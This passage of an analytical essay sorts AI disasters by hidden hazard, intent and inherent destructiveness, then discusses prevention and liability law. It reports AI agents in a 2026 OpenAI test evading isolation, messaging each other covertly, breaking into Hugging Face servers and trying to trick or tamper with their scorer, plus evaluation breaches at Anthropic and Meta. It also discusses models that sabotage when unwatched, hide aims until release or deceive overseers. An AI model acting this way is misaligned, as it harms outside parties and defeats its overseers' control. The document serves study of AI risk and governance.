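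The measure also tracks whether a model's results are consistent, which can differ from whether its goals are. For software, Hägele and colleagues compare the number of tests a model's code passes against a perfect score. If a model deliberately sabotages one job in ten, failing every test, and does the other nine perfectly, the average error is 0.1, the bias² is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The formula classes 90 per cent of that error as incoherent. A scheming system that acts only when nobody is watching could get a similar score.

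Hägele and colleagues believe that the training goals for their tasks were close to what people really wanted, but they worry that bias would come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing, because more capable models would pursue the flawed reward more accurately. Shah and colleagues' story about the coding system and the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares both involve a flawed reward of this kind. The models in the study also date from the first half of 2025.

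The study is modest evidence against the idea that ability alone makes a system consistently pursue one goal. It doesn't affect Nielsen's argument, which doesn't depend on a system having the wrong goal. It also doesn't show that incoherent systems are safe, since an erratic system with enough power could still cause great harm.

### What counts as the technology

Whether AI is inherently destructive also depends on what "technology" refers to. Chess programs and spam filters are AI, and nobody expects them to devastate civilization. Calling AI inherently destructive is as crude as saying the same of nuclear physics, which led to medical scanners as well as bombs.

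A training method is a more reasonable candidate for inherent destructiveness. Yudkowsky and Soares refer to present techniques, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that some methods cause more trouble than others. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is notorious for this when it maximizes a single score over a long period. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a boat-racing program that learned to circle the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, they expect such systems to be ineffective in the real world more often than dangerous.

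One could also mean a particular model with particular access. The same coding model is much less dangerous if it can only suggest changes than if it can release them without review. Even one model may not stay the same, since Esvelt's result shows that anyone who can download a model may be able to retrain it cheaply.

Describing a technology more narrowly makes it easier to present as inherently destructive. Cars in general are not inherently destructive, but a car without brakes at the top of a steep hill will crash no matter who is in it. Likewise, the description "this model, with control of the power grid and nobody monitoring it" already includes the users' carelessness. Almost any accident would count as technology-fated if the description of the technology included enough of what went wrong.

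A similar problem arises because Bostrom counts institutional designs as technologies. One could then describe AI and the competitive market that produces it as a single technology. A disaster caused by rivalry would count as technology-fated, and the difference between Type-0 and Type-2a would disappear.

A sensible rule is to count as part of a technology only what its users could not readily change. For a collider, that means the particles, their energy and the laws of physics. For an AI model, it normally excludes the model's permissions, its instructions and the people who monitor it, since its owners can change all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a superintelligence could get whatever access it wanted, so its owners' restrictions would make no difference. On their view, the model alone is the technology, and it is dangerous wherever anyone runs it. Narayanan and Kapoor's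 view implies that nobody can tell how destructive a model is without knowing what its owners allow it to do.

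## The three sorting rules applied to cases

An event counts as a hidden hazard if the people who went ahead had no specific and credible warning of it. It counts as an unintended harm if nobody meant to cause it. It counts as the work of an inherently destructive technology if ordinary, competent use of the same technology would have led to the harm anyway. The classification depends on what investigators can find out, and people often dispute the facts.

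### The Uber crash of 2018

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the poor vision systems of self-driving cars. But as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

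The hazard was not hidden, because the engineers knew they had disabled a device meant to stop cars from hitting people, even though they couldn't have known that this pedestrian would cross this road. They would have had a slightly better claim to ignorance if the first explanation had been right, since it is hard to predict which scenes a vision system will misread.

Nobody intended the death, but the car didn't brake because its engineers had decided that it shouldn't brake by itself. The crash therefore hardly qualifies as an accident under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, which requires a system to behave in unintended ways. The intent rule gives a more sensible answer if it is applied to the harm rather than the behaviour.

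The car would probably have stopped if its emergency brake had been on, so the death doesn't show that self-driving cars are inherently destructive. The engineers could have turned the brake back on at any time, so disabling it was part of how they used the car. In Bostrom's scheme, the crash looks like a tiny Type-2a case, because competition encouraged people to take a risk they could see. An agreement among car companies to keep emergency brakes on would have removed the fear of looking worse than rivals, but not the wish to impress the boss.

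### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where people share AI models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI (2026), in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, attributes most of the activity to a research model it never meant to release.

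The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave one another messages, got online and looked for answers elsewhere. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93 per cent were among those 198. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

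METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the agents' motives, working at OpenAI for six days in total (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*; summarized in Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in their recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They already had a way to cheat but feared that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

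The scoring also gave the agents little reason to stop. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, citing Fortune, reports that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent got the same score for admitting failure as for being caught cheating. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar conduct.

Some people at OpenAI had seen signs of the danger beforehand. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, which staff traced to the board before deciding the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a shared service, and the security team rebuilt it. The leaders who handled that problem didn't know about the board, and the tests resumed.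 The case resembles the Challenger launch, where the warning existed inside the organisation but did not stop the people who decided to launch.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also pointed out, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the company had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. No court has ruled on his claims. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes OpenAI's reply that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. That reply does little to support a claim of ignorance, because a problem every lab has identified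 isn't hidden, although some labs may have identified it only after July.

Bonta and OpenAI also give different accounts of how the company found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that its own monitoring alerted it on 19 July, and that it made the connection the next day and then notified Hugging Face. Either way, not noticing an attack in progress is different from not knowing that such an attack could happen. The agents' route did surprise people. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented". But OpenAI was testing whether its agents could break into computer systems, and it knew that agents sometimes cheat, which was enough warning for a careful tester to watch them closely.

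No human directed the attack, so no person intended the harm. Whether the agents intended it is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the models had not been explicitly hacking but only completing a task, and quoted a Hugging Face engineer who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But in transcripts that OpenAI published in August, one agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential, that this was "arguably unauthorized", and that it wanted the solution. A few others recognized the attack as unethical and refused to take part. Agents that had this information and went ahead were misaligned in Shah and colleagues' sense, rather than merely mistaken.

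The remaining question is whether ordinary use would have led to the break-in anyway, and the answer is mostly no. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had left off safeguards it applies to released products. It later found that ChatGPT's surrounding instructions and software can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the same test. It also calculated that its monitors, had they been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, these are OpenAI's own measurements, and a hundredfold lower chance per run still produces as many expected break-ins if the company does a hundred times as many runs. One could also argue that, for a model that exists only for research, testing without the usual safeguards is ordinary use.

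### Anthropic's evaluation breaches

Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. A model can get into a real system by breaking out of the test, as OpenAI's agents did, or because the testers mistakenly left the system within its reach.

If such a mistake caused Anthropic's breaches, its testers can claim ignorance more plausibly than Uber's engineers or OpenAI's staff, since they would presumably have fixed the faulty set-up if they had known about it. But anyone who tests a model that can hack knows that a set-up mistake could expose real targets, and ordinary checking might have revealed this one. The risk was therefore not hidden in Bostrom's sense, even if nobody knew about the fault that led to the breaches.

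No person intended the breaches, but the models may have. A breach was a mistake if everything available to the model suggested that the organisation's computers were part of the exercise, and misalignment if the model had signs that they were real and carried on. If the breaches needed a faulty set-up, ordinary use of the technology would not have caused them. If the models broke out of a sound set-up, whether ordinary use would have caused the breaches depends, as in the OpenAI case, on which safeguards were missing.

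Later developers can't make the same plea. Press reports and lawsuits have since added more incidents. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other groups against five AI companies, mentions an attempt to hack a university library, access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Some of these events took place before July. But after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures, anyone who ran a hacking test without checking whether it could reach real systems ignored a specific warning. The same set-up error would be less surprising in September than in June.

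### A model that hides its aims until release

Suppose a developer runs all the tests standard at the time on a new model and finds nothing wrong. Once the model is in wide use, it begins to pursue harmful aims it had concealed, and civilization collapses.

The developer did not know about this model's aims. But researchers have already shown that models can behave differently under test, so a careful developer in 2026 would doubt the results. The case therefore fails the ignorance rule, though it would have passed if the developer had released the model before anybody had thought of such concealment. The standard for ordinary testing also changes over time. By the end of August 2026, OpenAI required monitoring of its more powerful models' reasoning in all training and evaluations where they can use tools. If that becomes normal across the industry, a developer who skips it will no longer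 look like one of Bostrom's normally responsible actors, even if the same tests would have seemed thorough a year earlier.

By contrast, the answer is yes under both of the other rules. No person wanted the collapse, and the dangerous aims are part of the model itself, so they would have appeared under any owner who gave it ordinary permissions. This is the AI case most like a Type-0 event if collapse was close to certain and coordinated developers would have released the model based on the same tests.

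### The would-be dictator

In the discussion under *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Bensinger describes a would-be dictator who fails to make an AI system do what he wants. If the system escaped his control and destroyed civilization, Bensinger would count this as an accident.

The man's harmful plan is a form of misuse, but it isn't what killed everyone. If the intent rule asks whether anyone meant the harm that happened, nobody did, because he wanted subjects to rule. The boundary is blurry if the system obeys him for a while. For example, if it kills a million of his opponents on his orders and then kills everyone else on its own, the first million deaths are intended and the rest aren't.

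Bensinger also argues that events would unfold in basically the same way as in other accidents. This bears more on destructiveness than on intent, since it implies that a kind and careful owner would have lost control too. If so, the answer under the destructiveness rule is also yes. If a careful owner could have kept control, the man's recklessness mattered and the answer is no.

Under the ignorance rule, the case isn't Type-0, because the danger of losing control of advanced AI is widely known. The man may have been sure that he would be the exception, but that would be overconfidence about a known hazard. None of Bostrom's types fits well. The man didn't want to destroy civilization, so he isn't part of the apocalyptic residual and the case isn't Type-1. It would be Type-2a if he acted because he feared a rival would seize power first.

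### A launch to beat a rival

A developer that launches an unsafe system because a more reckless rival is close behind knows about the risk, so the ignorance rule excludes this case from Type-0. People in government reason in much the same way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and the adversaries' machine-speed operations put it at a disadvantage.

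Under the intent rule, a disaster would count as an accident, since the developer hopes the launch will succeed. Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intend" means seeking an outcome or merely being able to predict it. In the second sense, the classification would depend on the odds. A developer who expects a 5 per cent chance of disaster can hardly be said to intend one, but it is harder to call the disaster unintended if the expected chance is 95 per cent.

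The technology was inherently destructive if no amount of care could have made it safe. In that case, the race only determined who set it off and when. If another year's work would have made the system safe, the developer's haste caused the damage. Either way, the case is Type-2a on Bostrom's account if the developer would have held back without the race.

### The verdicts compared

The table adds the strangelet experiment and Castle Bravissimo, the bomb test that ignites the air.

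| Case | Was the hazard hidden? | Was the harm unintended by any person? | Would ordinary use have caused it anyway? | Nearest Bostrom type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash, 2018 | No | Yes | No | Type-2a in miniature |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | No | Yes | Mostly no | None, or Type-2a if competition drove the haste |
| Anthropic's evaluation breaches, 2026 | No, though the faulty set-up was unknown | Yes | No | None |
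| Model that hides its aims until release | Only if nobody had warned of such concealment | Yes | Yes | Type-0 if hidden |
| Would-be dictator | No | Yes | Yes, if a careful owner would also lose control | None, or Type-2a if he feared a rival |
| Launch to beat a rival | No | Yes | Only if more time would not have made it safe | Type-2a |
| Surprising strangelets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Type-0 |
| Castle Bravissimo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Type-0 or Type-2a |

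The intent rule gives the same answer for all eight cases. It would separate them from a cult's deliberate release of a pathogen, but it doesn't distinguish a car crash from the end of the world. The other two rules do distinguish among the cases, and they often give conflicting answers. The clearest example is the dictator's case, where the hazard wasn't hidden because there had been a public warning, but the warning didn't make the system any easier to control.

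All three rules classify Castle Bravissimo the same way, but its type is still uncertain because none of them depends on whether rivalry led people to go ahead, the main difference between Type-0 and Type-2a. The METR and Redwood investigators didn't ask about rivalry either. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and excluded the company's safeguards. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If he proves this, the case would be closer to Type-2a.

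### Type-0 as a proper subset of unintended harm

Bostrom's types classify technologies rather than events, so for this comparison a Type-0 event is one in which a technology with a hidden risk devastates civilization in the way his definition describes. Every such event is unintended, because his definition requires the devastation to be inadvertent.

A Type-0 vulnerability can involve intended deaths, as long as the devastation of civilization is unintended. Suppose that a nuclear explosion would ignite the air, and that the Americans had skipped the Trinity test and first set off a bomb over an enemy city. They would have meant to kill the people in that city but not to end all life on land, so the bomb would have been just as good a candidate for Type-0.

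"Unintended" also has to mean unintended by people. Bostrom contrasts bad luck with coordination failure among those who decide to use a technology, a contrast that allows for a technology with aims of its own. The model that hides its aims might qualify as Type-0 even though it was working towards the devastation. If AI systems' intentions counted too, some Type-0 events would be intended, and Type-0 would no longer be a subset of unintended harm.

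Many unintended events are not Type-0. The Uber crash isn't, because the engineers knew about the hazard and because one death is far below Bostrom's threshold. Size is not the only difference, as examples with billions of deaths show:

- A developer launches a system that it knows may be unsafe, to beat a rival. The risk isn't hidden.
- A developer with a lead of six weeks misses a flaw that six months of study would have revealed. The risk is hidden, but only because of the race.
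- A collider that physicists believe to be safe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the Earth, and does so. The risk is hidden and rivalry plays no part, but destruction was not the default outcome.

Nobody intended any of these disasters, but each fails a different part of the Type-0 definition. Type-0 events are therefore only a subset of unintended harms, so learning that a disaster was unintended is little evidence that it was Type-0.

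### How far the real cases go

No AI incident so far has come close to civilizational devastation. The Uber crash killed one person. The reports on Hugging Face describe intrusions and the theft of data and credentials. These cases are useful for checking whether the sorting rules give sensible answers when the facts are complicated, but not for estimating how likely a Type-0 catastrophe is.

Counting incidents doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Calculating a rate would also require the number of test runs, and the result would be a rate of escapes from tests, which has no known relation to the chance of a disaster.

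Delangue, whose company was the victim of the break-in, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) describes this as a personal estimate, not something the investigation measured. One of the three investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, instead called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents' ability to get past controls and cooperate, which would matter more in more capable systems, gives the investigator's view some support, but it is evidence about a danger that people can now see.

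Small incidents are even less informative about hidden dangers. At OpenAI, the agents left traces for two months before they reached Hugging Face, and some staff noticed. A strangelet might give no warning, because the first one to grow would destroy the Earth. A long run of harmless experiments would be some evidence against a danger present in every experiment, but not against one that a new machine creates for the first time.

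## What each sorting rule implies for prevention and liability

The sorting rule affects how people try to prevent the next disaster. People who blame ignorance will want more study, staged testing and perhaps delay. People who sort by intent will want to make systems more reliable if the harm was unintended, and to control who can use them if it was deliberate. If a technology is destructive in anyone's hands, the obvious step is to restrict its development. Lawyers use versions of all three rules when they decide who must pay for harm.

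### Study, staged testing and delay

Some hazards can be assessed through research, while others become apparent only with time. Physicists could determine whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the air by measuring nuclear reactions, as they later did at Oak Ridge. If chlorofluorocarbons had been adopted more slowly, chemists would have had more time to notice the damage to the ozone layer. Testing in stages would not help against a strangelet because there would be no warning.

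Bostrom calls extra caution and risk assessment a "weak and limited strategy" against vulnerabilities in general. One actor's added caution does basically nothing about a Type-1 or Type-2b vulnerability and may do little about Type-2a. It could help against Type-0 if that actor is the pivotal one, presumably whoever is about to use the technology first, but the benefit disappears if incautious actors soon follow with the same technology.

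Suppose a laboratory studies a new technology for an extra year, finds that using it would be devastating, and publishes a warning. Ten other laboratories could build the same thing, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of disbelieving the warning and going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The careful laboratory has probably only delayed the disaster, although other people now know about the danger and have a chance to intervene.

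Bostrom also points out that risk assessment lowers risk only if it leads to some other measure. The Brookhaven collider ran despite Kent's criticism of its safety review, and OpenAI's tests continued despite an early alarm.

Assessing a hazard can add to the danger, because the findings may help someone do harm. Keeping them secret protects against attackers, but people can avoid an accident only if they know about the hazard. A public warning that a bomb would ignite the air would also have told anyone who wanted to end the world how to do it.

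Urging people to be careful works best when they are merely mistaken. Bostrom doubts that it works when the cause is a coordination problem. He is also unsure whether more caution would be good in general, and would encourage it mainly where the worst outcome is global.

Governments could supply the missing coordination, for example by making every country wait ten years before testing a bomb that might ignite the air. But Bostrom leaves open whether stronger governments would raise or lower Type-0 risk. A single world authority might raise it because it would probably rely on one official safety assessment. Rival governments might each commission their own, which would make a hidden flaw more likely to be found.

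### Reliability and access

Reliability engineering can increase the misuse risk that access control is meant to reduce. An AI system that follows instructions more reliably is less likely to injure its user by accident, but it is also more useful to a cultist who asks it for a virus. Background checks might keep the cultist from using the system, but they wouldn't stop it from misreading an honest user's request.

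Biology laboratories already control access in this way. After someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the United States tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens. Institutions that handle these pathogens must assess whether their employees are suitable, and federal agencies vet the employees too. Bostrom sees two weaknesses. People rejected in one country can look for another with laxer rules, and the checks still focus on samples of microbes, although information and equipment increasingly matter more.

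Bostrom also thinks that reducing the number of malicious people would help less than one might expect. Halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be. It might let one person kill a million people, or a hundred million, or everyone, and he treats these as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of malicious people matters only if civilization could survive the smaller number but not the larger one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the number of attackers needed could lie anywhere within a range of three to six orders of magnitude, halving would make the difference in 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

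Applying the intent rule only to human intentions leads to poor advice about AI agents. No person meant to attack Hugging Face, so under the rule the break-in belongs with the cleaning robot's broken vase, and the remedy is better engineering. Ordinary reliability engineering assumes that faults occur without regard to the defences against them, as when a cosmic ray flips a random bit of memory, but OpenAI's agents searched for ways around their restrictions. The defences that matter against such agents resemble those that companies use against human intruders, such as isolated networks, limited credentials and constant monitoring.

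### Restricting development

Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because civilization would stagnate permanently. But he favours giving up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear energy slightly cheaper but would also make it easier to produce material for bombs. He would also rather have a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA for everyone than let anyone buy a machine that does it.

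Bostrom's general principle is differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It can help even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible, since a defence is more useful if it arrives before the weapon. He uses this to answer scientists who say that somebody else will do the dangerous work if they don't. If a scientist's work had no effect on when the discovery came, it would be a waste of time. If it does bring the discovery forward, the timing may matter. Suppose a weapon, once invented, carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each month until a defence is ready on a fixed date. Delaying the weapon by one month then lowers the total risk by nearly one percentage point.

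The principle depends on clues about which technologies are dangerous, and for Type-0 vulnerabilities those clues are missing or misleading. Governments could restrict whole classes of work that create unprecedented conditions, but most of the work they stopped would be harmless, and they might still miss the dangerous experiment.

For advanced AI, the clues are public, and Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt because they believe nobody could build superintelligence safely now. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil partly agrees with their premise. He writes that no rules short of a global ban on models above some level of capability could ensure safety. But he would rather make developers pay for the harm and risks they create than have governments impose that ban. His approach raises the question of whom the law should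 hold responsible.

### Grades of fault

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, distinguishes four states of mind. The table applies two of them, recklessness and negligence, to AI developers.

| State of mind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wanted the harm | A developer builds a system to kill people |
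| Knowledge | The person was practically certain of the harm, whether or not they wanted it | A developer sells a medical system that it is sure will poison a patient |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A developer releases a system although its own tests show a serious danger |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't | A developer skips the tests that would have shown the danger |

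Krueger and his critics were arguing mostly about the middle of this scale, where neither "accident" nor "misuse" fits well. The scale distinguishes developers who want a disaster, those who expect one, and those who ought to have expected one. Applying it also requires judging the risk itself, since taking a justifiable risk isn't reckless. A developer might claim that beating a more dangerous rival justified a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a court would then have to decide how much risk was acceptable.

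Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so a developer who underestimates it is judged less harshly. A developer who launches a system believing that it carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, with no good reason to take that risk, is reckless. One who launches the same system after sincerely but carelessly estimating the risk at one in a million is at most negligent, although the danger to everyone else is the same.

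Bostrom's normally responsible actors fall below the lowest level of fault if the ordinary scrutiny they apply is also reasonable scrutiny. In that case, no one is at fault in a Type-0 disaster.

### What a careful person could foresee

Negligence depends on which harms a reasonable person could have foreseen. In 1951, for example, the crew of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil leak into Sydney harbour, and sparks from welding on a wharf eventually set it alight. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, ruled in 1961 that the ship's operators did not have to pay the wharf's owners for the fire. On the evidence in that case, the operators couldn't reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water.

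The owners of two other ships damaged in the fire also sued. Their lawyers presented different evidence, and in 1966 the Privy Council held the same operators liable. It found that a competent ship's engineer would have known there was a small risk of fire, and that the operators had no good reason to run even a small risk when they could easily have stopped the leak. Courts reached opposite conclusions about the same fire because they had different evidence about what an engineer would have known. An AI case decided under the ignorance rule would depend just as much on the evidence.

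A person can be negligent without foreseeing exactly how the harm will happen, and Krueger holds AI developers to a similar standard. In 1963 the House of Lords considered the case of a boy who had knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole in Edinburgh and was severely burned in the explosion. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the workmen who left the lamps there should have realized that a child might get burned, and that was enough to make them negligent.

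Weil's main objection to negligence is that it would make AI developers adopt only established safety practices. Courts compare a defendant's conduct with what a reasonable developer would do, and nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system safe. Negligence therefore gives developers little reason to look for hazards nobody else has found or protections nobody else uses.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

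The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, though the injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Under its preamble, companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers, even if customers use the software only over the internet.

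A manufacturer can still escape liability through what the preamble calls the "development risk defence". It must prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". The standard is the most advanced knowledge anyone could access, not what the manufacturer knew.

This defence is narrower than Bostrom's idea of a hidden risk. A risk can be hidden in his sense if ordinary scrutiny misses it, whereas a manufacturer loses the defence if better scrutiny would have found the defect. Suppose a company's safety analysis contains an arithmetical error that its reviewers overlook. The risk could be hidden in Bostrom's sense, but the company would probably have no defence, because the science of the time was good enough to reveal the defect. Its defence would be much stronger if the danger came from a physical effect that nobody had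 discovered.

An AI model that conceals its aims is harder to classify. Its developer could argue that no existing test would have revealed this model's aims. The injured person could reply that the risk of concealment was well known. An English judge faced a similar problem in 2001, under the British law implementing the EU's earlier product-liability directive. The claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus but had no way to identify the infected bags. The judge ruled that the defence did not cover a known risk, even if nobody could detect it in the individual product. EU courts need not follow that ruling, but if they applied it to AI, a developer who had been warned that models can deceive their testers could not use the defence.

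The defence may also weaken with time. The directive refers to the state of knowledge when the product went on the market "or" during the period when it was under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control of software as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs its model on its own servers might therefore lose the defence if researchers discovered a danger two years after release and the developer kept the model running unchanged. Courts will have to decide how the two periods relate.

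Member states can remove the defence. They may keep existing laws that hold manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new laws of this kind for specific categories of product, if the laws are proportionate and serve the public interest. The same undiscoverable defect in an AI product could therefore lead to compensation in one country but not in another.

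The directive leaves out much of the harm that AI might do. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used the directive to recover the costs of the break-in.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

American law treats abnormally dangerous activities more severely than ordinary products. These activities are uncommon and can create large risks for other people even when done carefully. As Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for the injuries that result, even after taking reasonable precautions. This rule is close to sorting by inherent destructiveness, because the defendant's intentions and care make no difference.

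Weil wants courts or legislatures to apply strict liability to advanced AI. Developers receive much of the benefit from a new system while other people bear much of the risk, and making developers pay for the harm would give them a reason to reduce it, by looking for new protections as well as adopting familiar ones. Courts would also not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites an article by Renee Henson that also defends strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI models.

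Whether AI fits the legal category depends on how a court describes the activity. Using AI is hard to call uncommon, since hundreds of millions of people do it. But very few companies train the most capable models, so a court could apply the category to training and releasing systems whose behaviour their makers can't reliably predict or control.

Ordinary damages do not deter the largest disasters because, as Weil points out, a catastrophe could bankrupt the company responsible or leave no working courts to order payment. He therefore wants courts to impose punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, in cases that could easily have ended much worse. In his example, an AI system that runs a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer harm worth $100,000, a total of $10 million. The jury finds that using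 the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would then receive another $20 million, so the company would pay for the risk as well as the injuries.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example in which the award is 200 times the actual loss. Existing law is an obstacle to such an award, because courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages and are reluctant to award large multiples of the loss. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. He also suggests that legislators require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would charge for the risk from the moment of release. Part of any punitive damages, he proposes, would go into a fund for AI safety.

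Ramakrishnan prefers to develop negligence law, which he considers flexible enough for general-purpose models and better at accounting for AI's benefits to people other than its developers. He, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung had earlier argued in *Lawfare* that lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil reports their concern that strict liability could hold back innovation, but replies that it would do so only where the risks exceeded the benefits. He adds that governments can subsidize work that benefits the public instead of letting developers leave the costs to others.

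Ramakrishnan's most worrying objection is that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Society relies heavily on developers to find them, so he thinks liability alone would be inadequate and in some respects perverse. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers investigate the risks properly.

This objection applies less to strict liability than to fault-based rules. Under strict liability, a company must pay whether or not it knew about a hazard, so ignorance is no legal excuse, although its internal records could still help a claimant prove that the system caused the harm. If punitive damages continue to depend on recklessness, however, knowing about a hazard can increase what the company pays, because an internal warning is good evidence that it was aware of the risk. Weil would relax the recklessness requirement,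 which would weaken the incentive to remain ignorant.

His plan also depends on small failures coming before large ones. He acknowledges that it would work badly if such warnings were rare, or if the cheapest ways to avoid small failures did little to prevent catastrophes. In the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he grants that liability could push companies to eliminate the small failures without doing much about the larger danger. Liability would also do little to deter physicists who were sure their collider was safe, because even an enormous judgement has a small expected cost if they believe its probability is 10⁻³⁵.

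Strict liability also depends partly on what people could have known. In its more recent restatement of American tort law, the American Law Institute calls an activity abnormally dangerous only if its risk is both foreseeable and highly significant. The dangers of dynamite and tigers, for example, were known. An activity that everyone reasonably considered harmless would not qualify, however much harm it caused.

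### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California has written foreseeability into its law on advanced AI. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

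- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes hazards that no one could foresee, such as an AI-designed compound whose destructive properties neither the system nor anyone else suspected. Such a compound might not fit the list either, since nobody would have been making a weapon and the system would not have escaped control. The developer's duties to assess and reduce catastrophic risk would not apply to it. Legislators would find it hard to require people to assess a danger no one could foresee, but they could still require general precautions, such as limits on what an AI system may make in a laboratory without human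 approval.

The definition still covers the better-known dangers. A model that hides its aims might evade control, and researchers have warned about this often enough to make it foreseeable. The Act's list of definitions doesn't explain "foreseeable". If courts read the word as they do in negligence cases, a developer could not avoid its duties by failing to look for dangers.

The Act also sets a fairly low threshold for the probability of harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts it with a version of New York's RAISE bill that required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A 5 per cent chance of disaster is foreseeable and material, but few people would call the disaster probable.

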